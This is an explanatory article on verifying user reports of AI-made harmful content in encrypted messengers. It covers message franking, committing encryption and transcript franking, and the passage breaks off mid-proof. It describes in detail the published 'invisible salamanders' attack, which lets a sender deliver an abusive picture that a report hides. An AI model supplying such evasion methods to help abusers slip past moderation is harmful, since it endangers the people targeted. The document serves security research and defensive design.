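# Reporting and tracing AI-generated harmful content in end-to-end encrypted messaging

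## What does end-to-end encryption hide, and what changes when harmful content is made by AI?

With end-to-end encryption (E2EE), only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message. The company that carries it (the platform) cannot. WhatsApp, which has three billion users, and the smaller Signal encrypt personal chats this way by default. E2EE protects journalists, officials and ordinary families from data breaches, dishonest employees and spying by the platform. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 119 research papers on moderating encrypted services, that it gives abuse the same privacy.

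End-to-end encryption (E2EE) makes content moderation harder. Moderation means deciding which content and accounts a service will remove, label or otherwise act on. For services that can read uploads, the standard method of detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is to compute a short fingerprint of every file and look it up in a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. A service that holds only encrypted data cannot do this. Coffren (2025), testifying to the US Senate Judiciary Committee for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, said that E2EE "blinds companies" to child exploitation on their services. The service can use only what it observes from outside the chat and what people in the chat choose to tell it.

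Suppose Alice uses a commercial AI tool to make a fake video of an election official and sends it to Bob over an encrypted messenger. Bob forwards it to a group, and Carol, a group member, reports it to a moderator. The moderator is whoever receives and judges reports, often the platform itself. Before the report, the platform carried the video twice without seeing it.

### Who holds the keys, and what the platform still sees

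A key is a secret number used to turn a readable message into ciphertext, which looks like noise, and back again. Most encryption on the internet runs between a user and a company. When a browser encrypts a form and sends it to a website, the website's server has the key and reads the form. *Outside Looking In*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), defines a service as end-to-end encrypted only if no one except the sender and the authorized recipients knows the keys. Companies that route, store or back up the data have the ciphertext but not the keys, so they can't read it.

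End-to-end encryption (E2EE) applies to particular conversations rather than to a whole app. In its privacy FAQ, WhatsApp does not count messages to a business as end-to-end encrypted if the business stores them with Meta, WhatsApp's parent company. Anything a user sends to the Meta AI assistant goes to Meta, even from inside a group chat. Platforms can also withdraw E2EE. Instagram announced that it would end its optional E2EE on May 8, 2026. *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (Wicho, 2026) notes that the feature was off by default and unavailable in many places.

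Even where E2EE applies, it hides the content of messages much better than the information surrounding them. WhatsApp's European privacy policy (2026) covers users' phone numbers, internet addresses and phone models, and when they send and receive messages. Group names, descriptions and pictures are not encrypted. The company also keeps encrypted media files for up to 30 days so that recipients can forward them efficiently. WhatsApp says it does not routinely log who writes to whom, but it can check once it has identified a problem. It also knows which phone numbers belong to which group because it has to deliver the group's messages. Kamara and colleagues note that size and file type are metadata too. The platform might therefore know that Bob posted a large media file to a group of 80 people on the eve of an election, but not what the file showed.

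Signal collects far less data. Signal (2026) published its response to a grand jury subpoena from Washington, D.C., that listed 37 phone numbers and asked only when each account was created and when it last connected. Seven of the accounts did not exist. Signal had nothing from the period in question for 24 others, and it handed over data on the remaining six. Signal's *Government Requests* page lists another subpoena that the same court sent later in the year.

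How a platform can handle reports depends on whether it knows who sent each message. Scheffler and Mayer mostly consider services whose central server knows the sender and receiver, because widely used services typically work that way. Such a platform can confirm that a message came from Bob's account. A platform designed not to know the sender needs other cryptography to do this.

### What the encryption guarantees

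Scheffler and Mayer define end-to-end encryption by three properties. Confidentiality means that neither an eavesdropper nor the platform can tell the ciphertext from random bits. The formal test requires this to hold even when the attacker can choose messages and see them encrypted. Integrity means that the recipient's device can detect any change made in transit to a message or the header information sent with it. Authentication means that the people in a chat can confirm each other's identities through long-term secret keys stored on their devices.

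Signal's protocol, which WhatsApp also uses, adds deniability: nobody, including the recipient, can prove by cryptography that a given person wrote a given message. It sounds at odds with authentication, but the two fit together. Bob can be certain that the video came from Alice and still have nothing that would convince a stranger. If he leaks their chat, Alice can reply that he typed it himself, and no mathematics will contradict her. (A court might believe him anyway. Deniability limits what cryptography can prove and has no hold over witnesses or phone records.)

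Reporting conflicts with deniability because Carol wants a moderator to be sure that Bob sent her this video, which is close to the kind of proof that deniability rules out. Much of the cryptography of reporting is designed to give that assurance to one chosen moderator and nobody else.

### Hashes, MACs, commitments and signatures

Four standard tools do most of the work in these schemes.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns Alice's video, whatever its length, into 256 bits. The same video always gives the same bits, but changing one pixel gives an unrelated result. A perceptual hash, by contrast, is designed so that a cropped or compressed copy has a hash close to the original's.

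A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. If Alice and Bob share a key and Alice sends a message with its tag, Bob can recompute the tag. If the two tags match, he knows that Alice sent the message and that it wasn't altered. But Bob also has the key and could have made the tag himself, so the tag can't prove to a third party, Carol, that Alice sent the message. This is a simple form of deniability.

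A commitment is a short value that fixes a message without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. Alice can make a commitment *c* = H(*r*, *m*) by hashing her message *m* with a long random number *r*. Anyone who holds *c* learns nothing about *m* until Alice reveals *r* and *m*, and she cannot find a different message that fits the same *c*. Without *r*, anyone who guessed the message could confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the result with *c*.

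Only the holder of a private key can make a digital signature with it, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *WhatsApp Security Paper Analysis*, a paper from an MIT course, describes how WhatsApp's software generates a long-term identity key when a user installs the app and uses it to sign other keys. If Alice had signed her video in this way, Bob could show the signature to anyone, and she would lose her deniability.

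### What "without breaking encryption" means

Scheffler and Mayer divide moderation into four stages, which fit Carol's report reasonably well. The first is the problem context: what harm the service wants to address, who the parties are, what counts as harmful content and what part encryption plays. Here the content might be deceptive media about an election. The second stage is detection, which Carol does in this case. The third is the response, which could range from a warning label to a ban on Bob's account, though a ban would be harsh if Bob believed the video. The fourth is transparency, which covers what users can learn about the system and how Bob can contest the decision. Reporting plays a larger role in some fields than in others. Of the few papers in the survey that dealt with misinformation, 71% relied mainly on users to report it.

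Scheffler and Mayer propose full client privacy as a test of whether such a system respects encryption. A moderation scheme has it if messages keep the same confidentiality, integrity and authentication as they would without moderation, and if neither the platform nor any other third party learns anything new. A spam filter that runs on Bob's phone and alerts only Bob would qualify. A scheme has partial client privacy if it keeps those guarantees for every message outside some class *C*, such as files that match a list, and lets designated outsiders read messages inside it. How much privacy remains depends on who defines *C*, since a broad enough class turns the whole service into an unencrypted one. Some researchers and civil society groups refuse to call such systems E2EE.

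Taken literally, full client privacy seems to exclude user reports too, since the moderator learns something new when Carol sends in the video. But Scheffler and Mayer object to automatic disclosure, and Kamara and colleagues argue that a report is different because one of the people in the conversation chose to reveal the message and the keys never left the participants' devices. This seems right, because encryption does not guarantee that the people who receive Alice's messages will keep them secret. WhatsApp warns in its policy that any user can take a screenshot of a chat and send it to the company or to anyone else.

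A workable meaning of "without breaking encryption" is that no third party learns anything about a message's content unless a participant chooses to send it. This definition excludes any design in which phones send the platform a hash of every message, since the platform could hash a political meme and look up who had shared it. Scheffler and Mayer "emphatically reject" such proposals. The definition also excludes scanning on the phone that automatically notifies an outsider. Whether it excludes tracing forwarded messages is contested. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message, Bob forwards it to Carol, and Carol reports it. Carol has agreed to reveal what she received from Bob, but neither Alice nor Bob has agreed to reveal what passed between them. For that reason, Kamara and colleagues hold that tracing is inconsistent with E2EE.

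### What changes when AI makes the content

End-to-end encryption works the same way whether or not AI made the content. Alice's fake and a genuine recording of the same official are both unreadable on the platform's servers. Harmful AI-made content sent this way can include sexual images of real people, synthetic CSAM, scams that impersonate someone the victim trusts, political fakes, and text that software writes and sends in bulk.

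Impersonation is the best documented of these inside encrypted apps. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the name of senior US officials, many of them to other current or former officials and their contacts. The FBI's December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), dated the activity back to 2023 and added officials' relatives and acquaintances as targets. It also described impostors continuing the conversation in an encrypted app. CyberScoop's report on the update named Signal as one such app. In a one-to-one chat of this kind, only the person the impostor is trying to fool could report the messages.

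Political fakes are plentiful, but most recorded cases come from places that outsiders can see. The OECD's *Kerala Police Investigate AI-Generated Defamatory Video Targeting PM and Election Commission* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, describes a case similar to Alice's video. Police in the Indian state of Kerala opened a case over an AI-generated clip that showed Prime Minister Modi and the country's Election Commission in a misleading light. The clip circulated on X, and the police could name both the platform and a user. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that a study by the fact-checkers Agência Lupa and the college FAAP counted at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June 2026, and that detection tools often failed to recognise them. Neither entry mentions private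 chats, but similar material does reach them. Sahoo's *A Critical Political Economy of Campaign Deepfakes in Indian Elections* (2026) studies deepfakes that spread on platforms such as WhatsApp, including one that was an official campaign video.

AI tools for making sexual images have become consumer products. The Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit, found more than 100 apps in Apple's and Google's app stores that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. To Vima reports that people had downloaded these "nudification" apps more than 700 million times.

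AI makes lists of known harmful files less effective, even on services that can read everything. These lists catch only files that somebody has already found, and a generator can make a new one for every recipient. AI can also vary the wording of bulk messages to avoid filters that look for repeated text, although the volume of messages can still expose the sender. WhatsApp gives the example of an account that sends 1,000 messages a minute, which it would probably ban as automated spam without reading the messages.

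Unlike a photograph or a typed rumour, an AI-generated video also involves the company that runs the generator. That company never sees Alice's chat with Bob, but it may have her account, her prompt and a record of when she made the video. Its tool may also have marked the file with provenance metadata (attached information about how the file was made) or a watermark (a signal hidden in the picture or sound). None of this evidence is guaranteed. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade such marks. It also reports that the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM are modified open-weight image models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, so no company has an account or log to consult.

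### Three separate questions about one video

Carol's report could lead an investigator to ask three things, and the evidence for each lies in a different place.

1. *Who sent this message?* Carol received the video from Bob, so the answer is Bob. Her word or a screen recording will not establish it, because, as *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) notes, users can easily forge recordings. Message franking, a cryptographic method that lets a recipient prove to the moderator what a given sender sent, addresses this question.

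2. *Who first sent this content?* That was Alice, at least on this platform. The answer depends on some trustworthy link between Bob's message to the group and Alice's message to Bob. An ordinary "forwarded" label is too weak for this, since Bob could run a modified app that leaves it off.

3. *What tool and account made it?* The evidence here is in the file, if a mark survives, and in the AI company's records, if there is a company. It may lead to an account that Alice opened under another name.

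Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If a friend who had never used the messenger made the video and gave it to Alice on a memory stick, a perfect trace through the messenger would end at Alice, while the AI company's logs would lead to the friend.

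## How can a recipient prove what an encrypted message said?

A moderator on a service that can read its users' messages can check a report against the platform's own copy, but an encrypted messenger has no readable copy. When Carol reports Bob, both the content and the claim that he sent it come from Carol's phone. She could be using a modified app to fabricate messages and get an innocent person banned. If her report is honest, Bob can still deny sending the message, and the moderator can't tell which of them is lying.

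Two simple remedies, storing ciphertexts and signing messages, are inadequate. The platform could store every ciphertext and ask Carol for the key to the disputed one, but that takes a great deal of storage, and the standard definition of secure encryption does not rule out a second key that decrypts the same ciphertext to a different message. If Bob's app instead signed everything he sends, Carol could prove what he wrote to his employer as easily as to the moderator, so he would lose deniability.

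Message franking is meant to let a platform's moderator, but nobody else, verify what a reported message said. Facebook introduced it in July 2016 for Secret Conversations, an optional encrypted mode of Messenger built on Signal's protocol. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) describes it as the first system to aim for reports that a platform could verify cryptographically. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) compares franking to stamping a message without learning its content, and sets three goals. First, a reported message must have come from the sender's device. Second, nobody outside the conversation, including Facebook, should learn a message's content unless a participant shares it. Third, nobody outside Facebook should be able to verify a report cryptographically.

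### Facebook's protocol, step by step

The protocol twice uses HMAC, a standard way of building a message authentication code (MAC) from a hash function, in this case SHA-256. HMAC's 256-bit output looks random to anyone without the key. Even someone who chooses the keys and messages freely has no practical way to find two different key-message pairs that give the same output. These two properties allow HMAC to serve as a commitment as well as a MAC.

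Suppose Bob sends Carol the sentence "He admits the count is rigged" along with the fake video. This example covers only the sentence, sent in a one-to-one chat, because the video travels by a different route, described below, and group chats add complications.

1. Bob's phone picks a random 256-bit number N_F, called a nonce, and packs it together with the sentence into a message M. It computes the franking tag T_F = HMAC(N_F, M), with N_F as the key. Then it encrypts M for Carol, destroys its other copies of N_F, and sends the ciphertext and T_F to the platform.

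2. The platform computes a stamp, R_F = HMAC(K_F, T_F || context). K_F is a secret key that only the platform holds, and the two bars mean that it joins the values end to end. The context consists of things the platform can see for itself, such as the sender, the recipient and the time. It forwards the ciphertext, T_F and R_F to Carol.

3. Carol's phone decrypts M, finds N_F inside, and computes HMAC(N_F, M) again. If the result differs from T_F, the app discards the message without displaying it. Otherwise it shows her the sentence and stores M, N_F, T_F, R_F and the context.

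4. If Carol reports the message, her phone sends the platform M, N_F, R_F and the context. The platform recomputes T_F from M and N_F, recomputes the stamp with its own key K_F, and compares the result with the R_F that Carol supplied. If they match, the platform knows that it stamped exactly this message, from Bob to Carol, at that time.

Until step 4 the platform has only T_F, from which it can learn nothing about Bob's sentence. It cannot even confirm a correct guess without N_F, which has 2^256 possible values.

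Without the context, Carol could easily frame Bob by sending herself something vile from a fake account and presenting the resulting stamp as proof that he sent it. The context prevents this because it identifies the fake account as the sender.

The platform doesn't need to store anything about individual messages, because the evidence is on Carol's phone, and she loses it if she deletes the chat. Facebook's app hid disappearing messages on time but kept their text for a short while so that recipients could still report them. Facebook also changed K_F periodically, so it presumably had to keep each old key for as long as it accepted reports about messages stamped with it.

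Alice's phone chose its own nonce when she sent the same words to Bob, so her tag and Bob's are unrelated, and the platform cannot tell from them that one message repeats the other. Carol's report proves only what Bob sent her. Bob holds separate proof of what Alice sent him, which he can use to report her.

### Sender binding and receiver binding

A reporting scheme has to resist cheating by both senders and recipients. Sender binding prevents a sender from delivering a readable message that the recipient cannot report, and receiver binding prevents a recipient from reporting a message that the sender never sent.

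Step 3 provides sender binding. Suppose Bob modifies his app to send random bits in place of T_F. The platform can't tell them from a genuine tag, which also looks random, so it will stamp them. But Carol's app will find that the tag doesn't match the message and, as Scheffler and Mayer describe it, treat the whole message as malformed, so Bob's message won't get through. Carol could disable this check on her phone, but that matters little because she would lose only her own ability to report.

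Receiver binding comes from the recomputation in step 4. To frame Bob, Carol needs a valid stamp on words he never sent. She cannot make a new stamp without K_F. She could reuse the stamp from one of his real messages only if she found another nonce and message that give the same T_F, and nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

The proof links a message to Bob's account and device. Facebook assumed that users' phones work as designed and carry no malware, so a verified report cannot rule out that someone else sent the message from Bob's unlocked phone, or that malware sent it. The proof also covers only one message at a time, so Carol can omit the messages around it.

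### What committing encryption adds

Facebook argued informally that its scheme was secure. *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2018) credits Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart with the first formal treatment, in 2017. The three defined the kind of encryption franking needs, which they called compactly committing authenticated encryption, and proved that Facebook's scheme for text messages meets the definition.

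Authenticated encryption, the ordinary kind used across the internet, prevents anyone without the key from reading a message or altering it unnoticed. Both guarantees assume a random key that the attacker doesn't know. In abuse reporting, the possible cheats are the sender and the recipient, who both know the key, and the sender may have chosen it. In the 2020 talk *Hunting Invisible Salamanders*, Grubbs compares encryption to a lockbox. People tend to assume that only one thing can come out of the box, whichever key opens it. Committing encryption guarantees this, unlike ordinary authenticated encryption.

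"Compactly" means that a short, fixed-length part of the ciphertext serves as the commitment, so the platform can stamp just 32 bytes however long Bob's message is.

Formally, such a scheme consists of four algorithms. Key generation picks a key K. Encryption turns K and a message M into a ciphertext C and a short tag B. Decryption takes K, C and B and returns M and an opening O. Verification takes M, O and B and either accepts or rejects. In Facebook's protocol, B is T_F and O is N_F. Receiver binding means that no attacker can feasibly find two different messages, each with an opening, that both verify against the same B. Sender binding means that no attacker can feasibly find a K, C and B for which decryption yields a message but verification rejects it. Schemes may also bind header data, which this description omits.

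The opening should be separate from the encryption key. If Carol had to hand over K to report a message, and Bob's app used K for more than one message, her report would expose the others. Because N_F opens only the commitment, Facebook could check the reported message without being able to read the rest.

Dodis and colleagues count three passes over each message in Facebook's scheme: one to compute the franking tag, one to encrypt, and one for the MAC that Signal's protocol puts on the ciphertext. These passes take negligible time for a sentence, but Facebook considered them too slow for a large video and protected attachments in another way.

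### How a picture could escape the report

In Secret Conversations, the sender's phone encrypted each attachment under a fresh key with AES-GCM, a fast and widely used form of authenticated encryption. It uploaded the encrypted file to Facebook, which returned an identifier. The phone then sent an ordinary franked message containing the identifier, the key and a SHA-256 hash of the encrypted file. The franking tag therefore committed the sender to the encrypted file and a key, which seems like it should be enough to prove what the attachment contained.

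A report contained the recent messages in the chat, with their openings. Dodis and colleagues learned from Facebook that its servers checked each message, fetched the encrypted file, checked its hash, decrypted it and added the picture to the report for a human to judge. If two messages pointed to the same stored file, the servers treated the second as a duplicate and left it out.

Suppose Alice wants Bob to see an abusive picture that he cannot report. She prepares one encrypted file that decrypts to a picture of a kitten with one key and to the abusive picture with another. She uploads the file once and sends Bob two messages, the first containing the key for the kitten and the second containing the key for the abusive picture. Bob sees both pictures. When he reports the chat, every check succeeds because Alice did send both messages and both keys do open the file. But the servers drop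 the abusive picture as a duplicate, so the moderator receives only the kitten picture and cryptographic proof that Alice sent it.

How can one file open to two pictures? AES-GCM encrypts by combining the file with a long stream of random-looking bits generated from the key, so a different key always gives a different result. Normally the wrong key gets caught, because the file also carries a MAC tag that won't match. But that tag comes from a simple formula. For a ciphertext consisting of a single block C, it is

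tag = C·h² + L·h + p

Here L encodes the length, and h and p are values computed from the key (p also depends on a nonce stored with the file). The arithmetic takes place in a finite number system with 2^128 elements, where division works much as it does with ordinary fractions. Alice chooses both keys, so she knows both sets of values and can require the two tags to agree:

C·h₁² + L·h₁ + p₁ = C·h₂² + L·h₂ + p₂

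This equation has one unknown, C, so she can solve it. In a longer file, she gives up the contents of one block to do this, and the other blocks only add known terms. She can't do the same with SHA-256, because it gives her no such equation to solve.

The two results also have to display as pictures, so Dodis and colleagues put each picture's data where viewers of the other format would ignore it. One picture was a JPEG and the other a BMP, an older image format. The BMP's data went inside a JPEG comment, which JPEG viewers skip. The JPEG's data went after the end of the BMP, because BMP viewers ignore anything beyond the length stated at the start of the file. The first four bytes of both files then had to encrypt to the same values, which happens for about one nonce in 2^32. A simple search on an ordinary quad-core processor found such a nonce in roughly three hours, and the same nonce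 worked for any other JPEG paired with a BMP of the same length. After that, producing a finished file took about 45 seconds.

In their demonstration, the recipient received a picture of a salamander and the abuse team received one of a kitten. They confirmed that both pictures displayed properly in the browser version of Messenger. The paper's title mentions "invisible salamanders" because Facebook called Secret Conversations messages "salamanders". They conjectured that the attack extends to video, which has more complex formats, but did not build a version for it.

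The flaw broke sender binding but not receiver binding, so Alice could avoid a report, but nobody could use the trick to frame her. Facebook paid a bounty and changed its servers to handle duplicates more carefully. It kept AES-GCM because updating everyone's app is expensive and a new encryption method would have to work alongside old versions. Dodis and colleagues objected that this left the underlying weakness in place and that a later change to the app or the servers could expose it again.

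This part of franking matters most for AI-made content because fake pictures and videos are what a moderator most needs to see. The 2017 security proof covered text, but pictures and video took the other route because of their size. A caption like Bob's is ambiguous without the clip, and a duplicate rule that looks harmless in a code review was enough to separate the two. Grubbs also describes a possible variant for group chats, in which a sender gives members different keys to one ciphertext so that they see different things. He calls it theoretical and leaves open whether any real messenger is vulnerable. A colleague of his made one ciphertext with 131,072 valid decryptions, so the number of available alternatives is not the obstacle.

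### Encryptment: hiding and committing in one pass

The thorough fix is to encrypt the attachment itself with a committing scheme. AES-GCM is fast because it calls the AES cipher only once for each block of the file, always with the same key. Dodis and colleagues proved that no scheme limited in this way can have receiver binding. Any receiver-binding scheme contains a collision-resistant hash function, and earlier researchers had shown that no one can build such a function with only one call per block to a cipher with fixed keys.

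So they began with a hash function instead. SHA-256 works through a file one block at a time. A compression function f takes a running value and the next block and returns a new running value, and the last of these is the hash. Normal hashing throws the intermediate values away. The new construction, which they call an encryptment, uses them to encrypt the file. With a fresh key K, a fixed public starting value IV, and file blocks M₁, M₂ and so on:

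V₀ = f(IV, K)

C₁ = M₁ ⊕ V₀, then V₁ = f(V₀, M₁ ⊕ K)

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ V₁, then V₂ = f(V₁, M₂ ⊕ K)

The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit, so that combining the result with either string gives back the other. The C values are the encrypted file, and the last V is the tag that commits to it (ignoring some padding). A recipient with K can compute V₀, use it to recover M₁, use that to compute V₁, and so on to the end. The app then compares the final value with the tag, so the same computation decrypts the file and performs the sender-binding check. Alice would have to find a collision in SHA-256 to produce a second key that decrypts the file to a kitten under the same tag.

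Dodis and colleagues calculate that the scheme needs at most *m* + 4 calls to f for a file of *m* 256-bit blocks, including the calls needed to protect many messages under one long-term key. A 10-megabyte video has 312,500 blocks, so it needs at most 312,504 calls. SHA-256's compression function takes 512 bits of input at a time, but the scheme fills only half of that with the file, so its one pass takes about twice as many calls as simply hashing the video. Facebook's three-pass scheme hashes the data twice and encrypts it once, so by that count the saving is roughly the encryption pass, much less than going from three passes to one suggests.

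An AES-based version would run very fast on processors with built-in AES instructions, though not as fast as AES-GCM. But its tag is only 128 bits long, so an attacker could expect to find a collision after about 2^64 attempts, which the paper describes as generally insufficient in practice. In 2020, Grubbs reported that committing schemes existed, but no standard covered them and few programming libraries offered them.

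### Which messengers use franking

According to *Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports...* (Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian, 2026), WhatsApp and Messenger both use lightweight franking, in which the company that carries the messages also judges the reports. The evidence is stronger for one app than for the other.

Facebook's own whitepaper on Messenger gives formulas, but it describes the optional Secret Conversations mode as of 2016 and 2017. In December 2023 the company, by then called Meta, began to encrypt personal Messenger chats end to end by default. Meta's *Building end-to-end security for Messenger* (2023) explains that the new system drew on both WhatsApp and Secret Conversations, and that Meta had to rebuild many parts of the protocol. The post doesn't mention franking. Today's Messenger may or may not encrypt attachments as Secret Conversations did, so the old weakness may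 be gone, or it may survive behind the server patch. The statement about WhatsApp comes from Gregoire and colleagues, who are academic researchers at the University of North Carolina, not Meta engineers. It is plausible, because the two apps share an owner and much of their encryption design.

There is less evidence about Signal and Apple's iMessage. According to Facebook's whitepaper, published nine years ago, other platforms using Signal's protocol had no comparable reporting feature, which would have included the Signal app. In the iMessage design that Bellare and Stepanovs analysed in 2020, the sender's device signs every ciphertext with a private key. Anyone with the sender's public key can check that signature, which makes it stronger evidence than a franking stamp in that respect, but worse for deniability. Their analysis concerns the encryption, though, and a signature on a ciphertext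 does not amount to a system for reporting abuse. Neither source settles what Signal or Apple can verify about a report today.

### Does franking leave the encryption intact?

Facebook claimed that letting users report abuse did not weaken its end-to-end encryption. Kamara and colleagues agree because, as with any user report, a participant chooses to disclose the message and the keys stay where they were. They say franking only adds a way for the platform to be sure the disclosed message is authentic.

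The argument holds for confidentiality. The platform receives 32 extra bytes with each message, which reveal nothing about the content. If the service already knows who is writing to whom, the stamp records no new metadata. A service designed to hide the sender from itself would need a different scheme. Integrity and authentication are unaffected.

Scheffler and Mayer point out that under franking, senders can no longer plausibly deny their messages to the moderator, though they can still do so to third parties who lack the moderator's key. If Bob says that Carol typed the message herself, the platform can now contradict him. This loss of deniability also affects messages that nobody reports, because every message arrives with a stamp that the recipient could use to prove to the platform who sent it.

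Bob keeps some deniability towards everyone else. If Carol publishes M, N_F and R_F in a newspaper, readers can't check the stamp without K_F. The platform could also have made the stamp itself, since whoever holds K_F can produce a valid one for any message, including one that Bob never wrote. This protects Bob against readers who want mathematical proof, but much less if the platform announces or tells a court that the report was genuine, because most people would take its word.

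The protection also depends on K_F staying secret. If the key leaked, outsiders could use it to check any stamp they knew was older than the leak, and to forge new ones. Bob would lose deniability for his old messages, and the platform could no longer trust reports that relied on that key. Changing the key from time to time limits both kinds of damage.

Whether franking leaves encryption "intact" therefore depends on whether deniability counts as part of encryption. Franking keeps all three properties in Scheffler and Mayer's definition, which does not include deniability. However, Signal's protocol is designed to provide deniability, and franking removes it with respect to the platform. The loss is probably small for Bob, who forwarded a video he believed. It is more serious for someone who mainly fears the platform, or a government that can compel the platform's help. Some critics go further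 and argue that franking makes it easier to introduce compelled tracing.

The legal limit may be different. *Content Moderation on End-to-End Encrypted Systems*, a legal analysis, examines whether a platform that helps detect abusive messages is "intercepting" private communications. Basic franking is among the easier cases, because the platform stamps a number it can't interpret and reads nothing until a recipient sends it the text. Kamara and colleagues endorse only schemes of this kind. They warn that newer variants could violate the end-to-end guarantee, and they ask platforms that deploy one to disclose exactly which properties it has.

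## Can a report cover a whole conversation, a group, or several providers?

Facebook's franking proves that Bob sent Carol one particular message. A moderator deciding whether to ban him usually needs to see the earlier messages too, so the large messengers already attach several to a report.

### What a report contains

WhatsApp receives the last five messages that a reported person or group sent to the user making the report, according to its *How to block and report someone* as of April 2025. It also receives the ID of the account or group, the time, and the type of message, such as text or video. WhatsApp does not notify the person reported. Anyone who reports a group leaves it automatically and needs an administrator's invitation to return.

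Users can also report a single message. WhatsApp added this option to its test versions in September 2021, as Mohan reported in *WhatsApp is reportedly making a big change to its message reporting feature*. Only that message goes to the moderators, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is working on reporting messages on Desktop*.

A Messenger report discloses more, up to 30 of the most recent messages in the conversation, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*. Carol's fake video doesn't fit neatly into Meta's categories. Meta creates no report if she files it as fake news, and it describes impersonation as accounts that pretend to be someone else, which is not quite what a doctored video does.

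The fullest description of what happens next comes from ProPublica, a news organisation that interviewed 29 current and former WhatsApp reviewers for a September 2021 investigation. WhatsApp had more than 1,000 contract workers in Austin, Dublin and Singapore. Each handled about 600 cases a day, or one every 48 seconds in an eight-hour shift. They could do nothing, put the account on a watch list or ban it, but they could not delete individual messages. Carol's report would probably have gone into the "Civic Bad Actor" category, which covered political hate speech and disinformation.

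Some of the errors that ProPublica found did not depend on whether a message was genuine. A poor translation tool raised a false alarm about children for sale and slaughter when the seller was offering young goats. In Brazil and Mexico, pranksters changed the names of their friends' groups to words that WhatsApp's software flagged, then reported the groups. The software banned many of the groups, and one reviewer estimated that tens of thousands of such cases came in at the peak. Franking would not have prevented these bans, because it authenticates messages, not group names.

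ProPublica first presented this work as undermining WhatsApp's privacy protections. Techdirt's *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't* (2021) objected that the article was attacking an ordinary report button. ProPublica then clarified that WhatsApp examines only threads that users have reported and does not break the encryption, according to Beebom's *WhatsApp Clarifies Spam User Reports Do Not Undermine End-to-End Encryption*. ProPublica had a better case about what WhatsApp disclosed. At the time, WhatsApp told users that it would receive "the most recent messages", but not how many or that outside contractors would read them. Its help page now gives the number of messages.

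### Why a genuine message can mislead

Suppose Carol asks Bob in a private chat for the best fake he has seen this week (message m₁). He sends the video with the sentence "He admits the count is rigged" (m₂), then adds "Convincing, isn't it?" (m₃). If Carol reports only m₂ and m₃, both pass every franking check, but Bob appears to be spreading a lie about an election because the report leaves out her request for a fake.

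This can happen even if Carol is honest. WhatsApp describes the five messages as ones sent *to* the person reporting. Taken literally, that description excludes everything Carol wrote. But ProPublica's sources described them as the reported message and the four before it in the exchange, which could include hers.

Basic franking lets users prove only what they received. A sender's own copy is weaker evidence because the recipient's app may have rejected what she sent. For example, Carol could garble m₁ so that Bob's app discarded it, then show the moderator a clean version as though Bob had read it.

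Timestamps don't solve the problem either. They might show that the platform accepted m₁ a few seconds before m₂, but not whether m₁ reached Bob's phone before he sent the video.

### Counting messages without reading them

Armin Namavari and Thomas Ristenpart of Cornell Tech propose a remedy in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*. For each two-person chat, the platform keeps four counters that record how many messages each person has sent and received. It can count ciphertexts as they pass without reading them.

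1. Carol's phone sends the encrypted message with a franking tag, as before. The platform adds one to her "sent" counter and issues an acknowledgement of sending. This contains the names of the two parties, the franking tag and Carol's two current counters, all stamped with a MAC under the platform's secret key.

2. Bob's phone decrypts the message and checks it against the tag. If they match, the phone notifies the platform, which adds one to his "received" counter and stamps an acknowledgement of receipt containing Bob's two counters.

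3. Both phones keep both acknowledgements. Either person can now report the message, including the one who wrote it, because the receipt shows that the other phone accepted it.

In the example, the counters change like this:

| Event | Carol: sent, received | Bob: sent, received |
|---|---|---|
| Carol sends m₁ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bob's phone accepts m₁ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bob sends m₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
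| Carol's phone accepts m₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Bob sends m₃ | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Carol's phone accepts m₃ | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Carol again reports only m₂ and m₃. The acknowledgement for sending m₂ carries Bob's counters at that moment, (1, 1), which show that the video was the first message he sent in the chat and that his phone had already accepted one from Carol. Her report doesn't include that message, so the moderator knows that a message is missing and where it belongs. The moderator can ask either of them for it, and Bob can prove what it said. If m₁ and m₂ had crossed, the acknowledgement would carry (1, 0), and Bob could not claim that he was answering her.

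The moderator's software assembles the acknowledgements into what Namavari and Ristenpart call a causality graph. The graph has a point for each time someone sends or receives a message, with each person's points in order, and a line connecting each message's sending to its receipt. Carol's report gives four points and two lines, with a gap before the first. The graph records what phones accepted, so it can't show that Bob read m₁ before he replied.

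Carol can also withhold the opening of a message while including its acknowledgements. The moderator then sees that she wrote something at that point but not what she wrote, which may suit users who are reluctant to disclose their own words.

An earlier design by Chen and Fischlin relied on the phones to record the order of messages. Namavari and Ristenpart describe how a modified app could exploit this. Bob could wait for bad news from Carol, reply with a joke, and attach data indicating that he had not yet received her message. Carol would see a cruel reply, but her report would show two messages that had crossed. With platform counters, Bob's phone cannot change the order once it has acknowledged her message.

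### The guarantees, and what they cost

Namavari and Ristenpart extend sender binding and receiver binding to whole conversations. *Transcript reportability* means that if an honest user's app accepts the messages it receives, the user can report any selection of messages from the conversation, including those the user sent and the other phone acknowledged. Their scheme achieves this perfectly, because the moderator repeats the check that the receiving phone already made on the franking tag.

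*Transcript integrity* concerns false reports. The attacker controls both phones and wins by getting the moderator to accept a report that contradicts the order of events the platform observed, or two reports that contradict each other. Namavari and Ristenpart prove that

Adv(integrity) ≤ Adv(MAC) + Adv(commitment)

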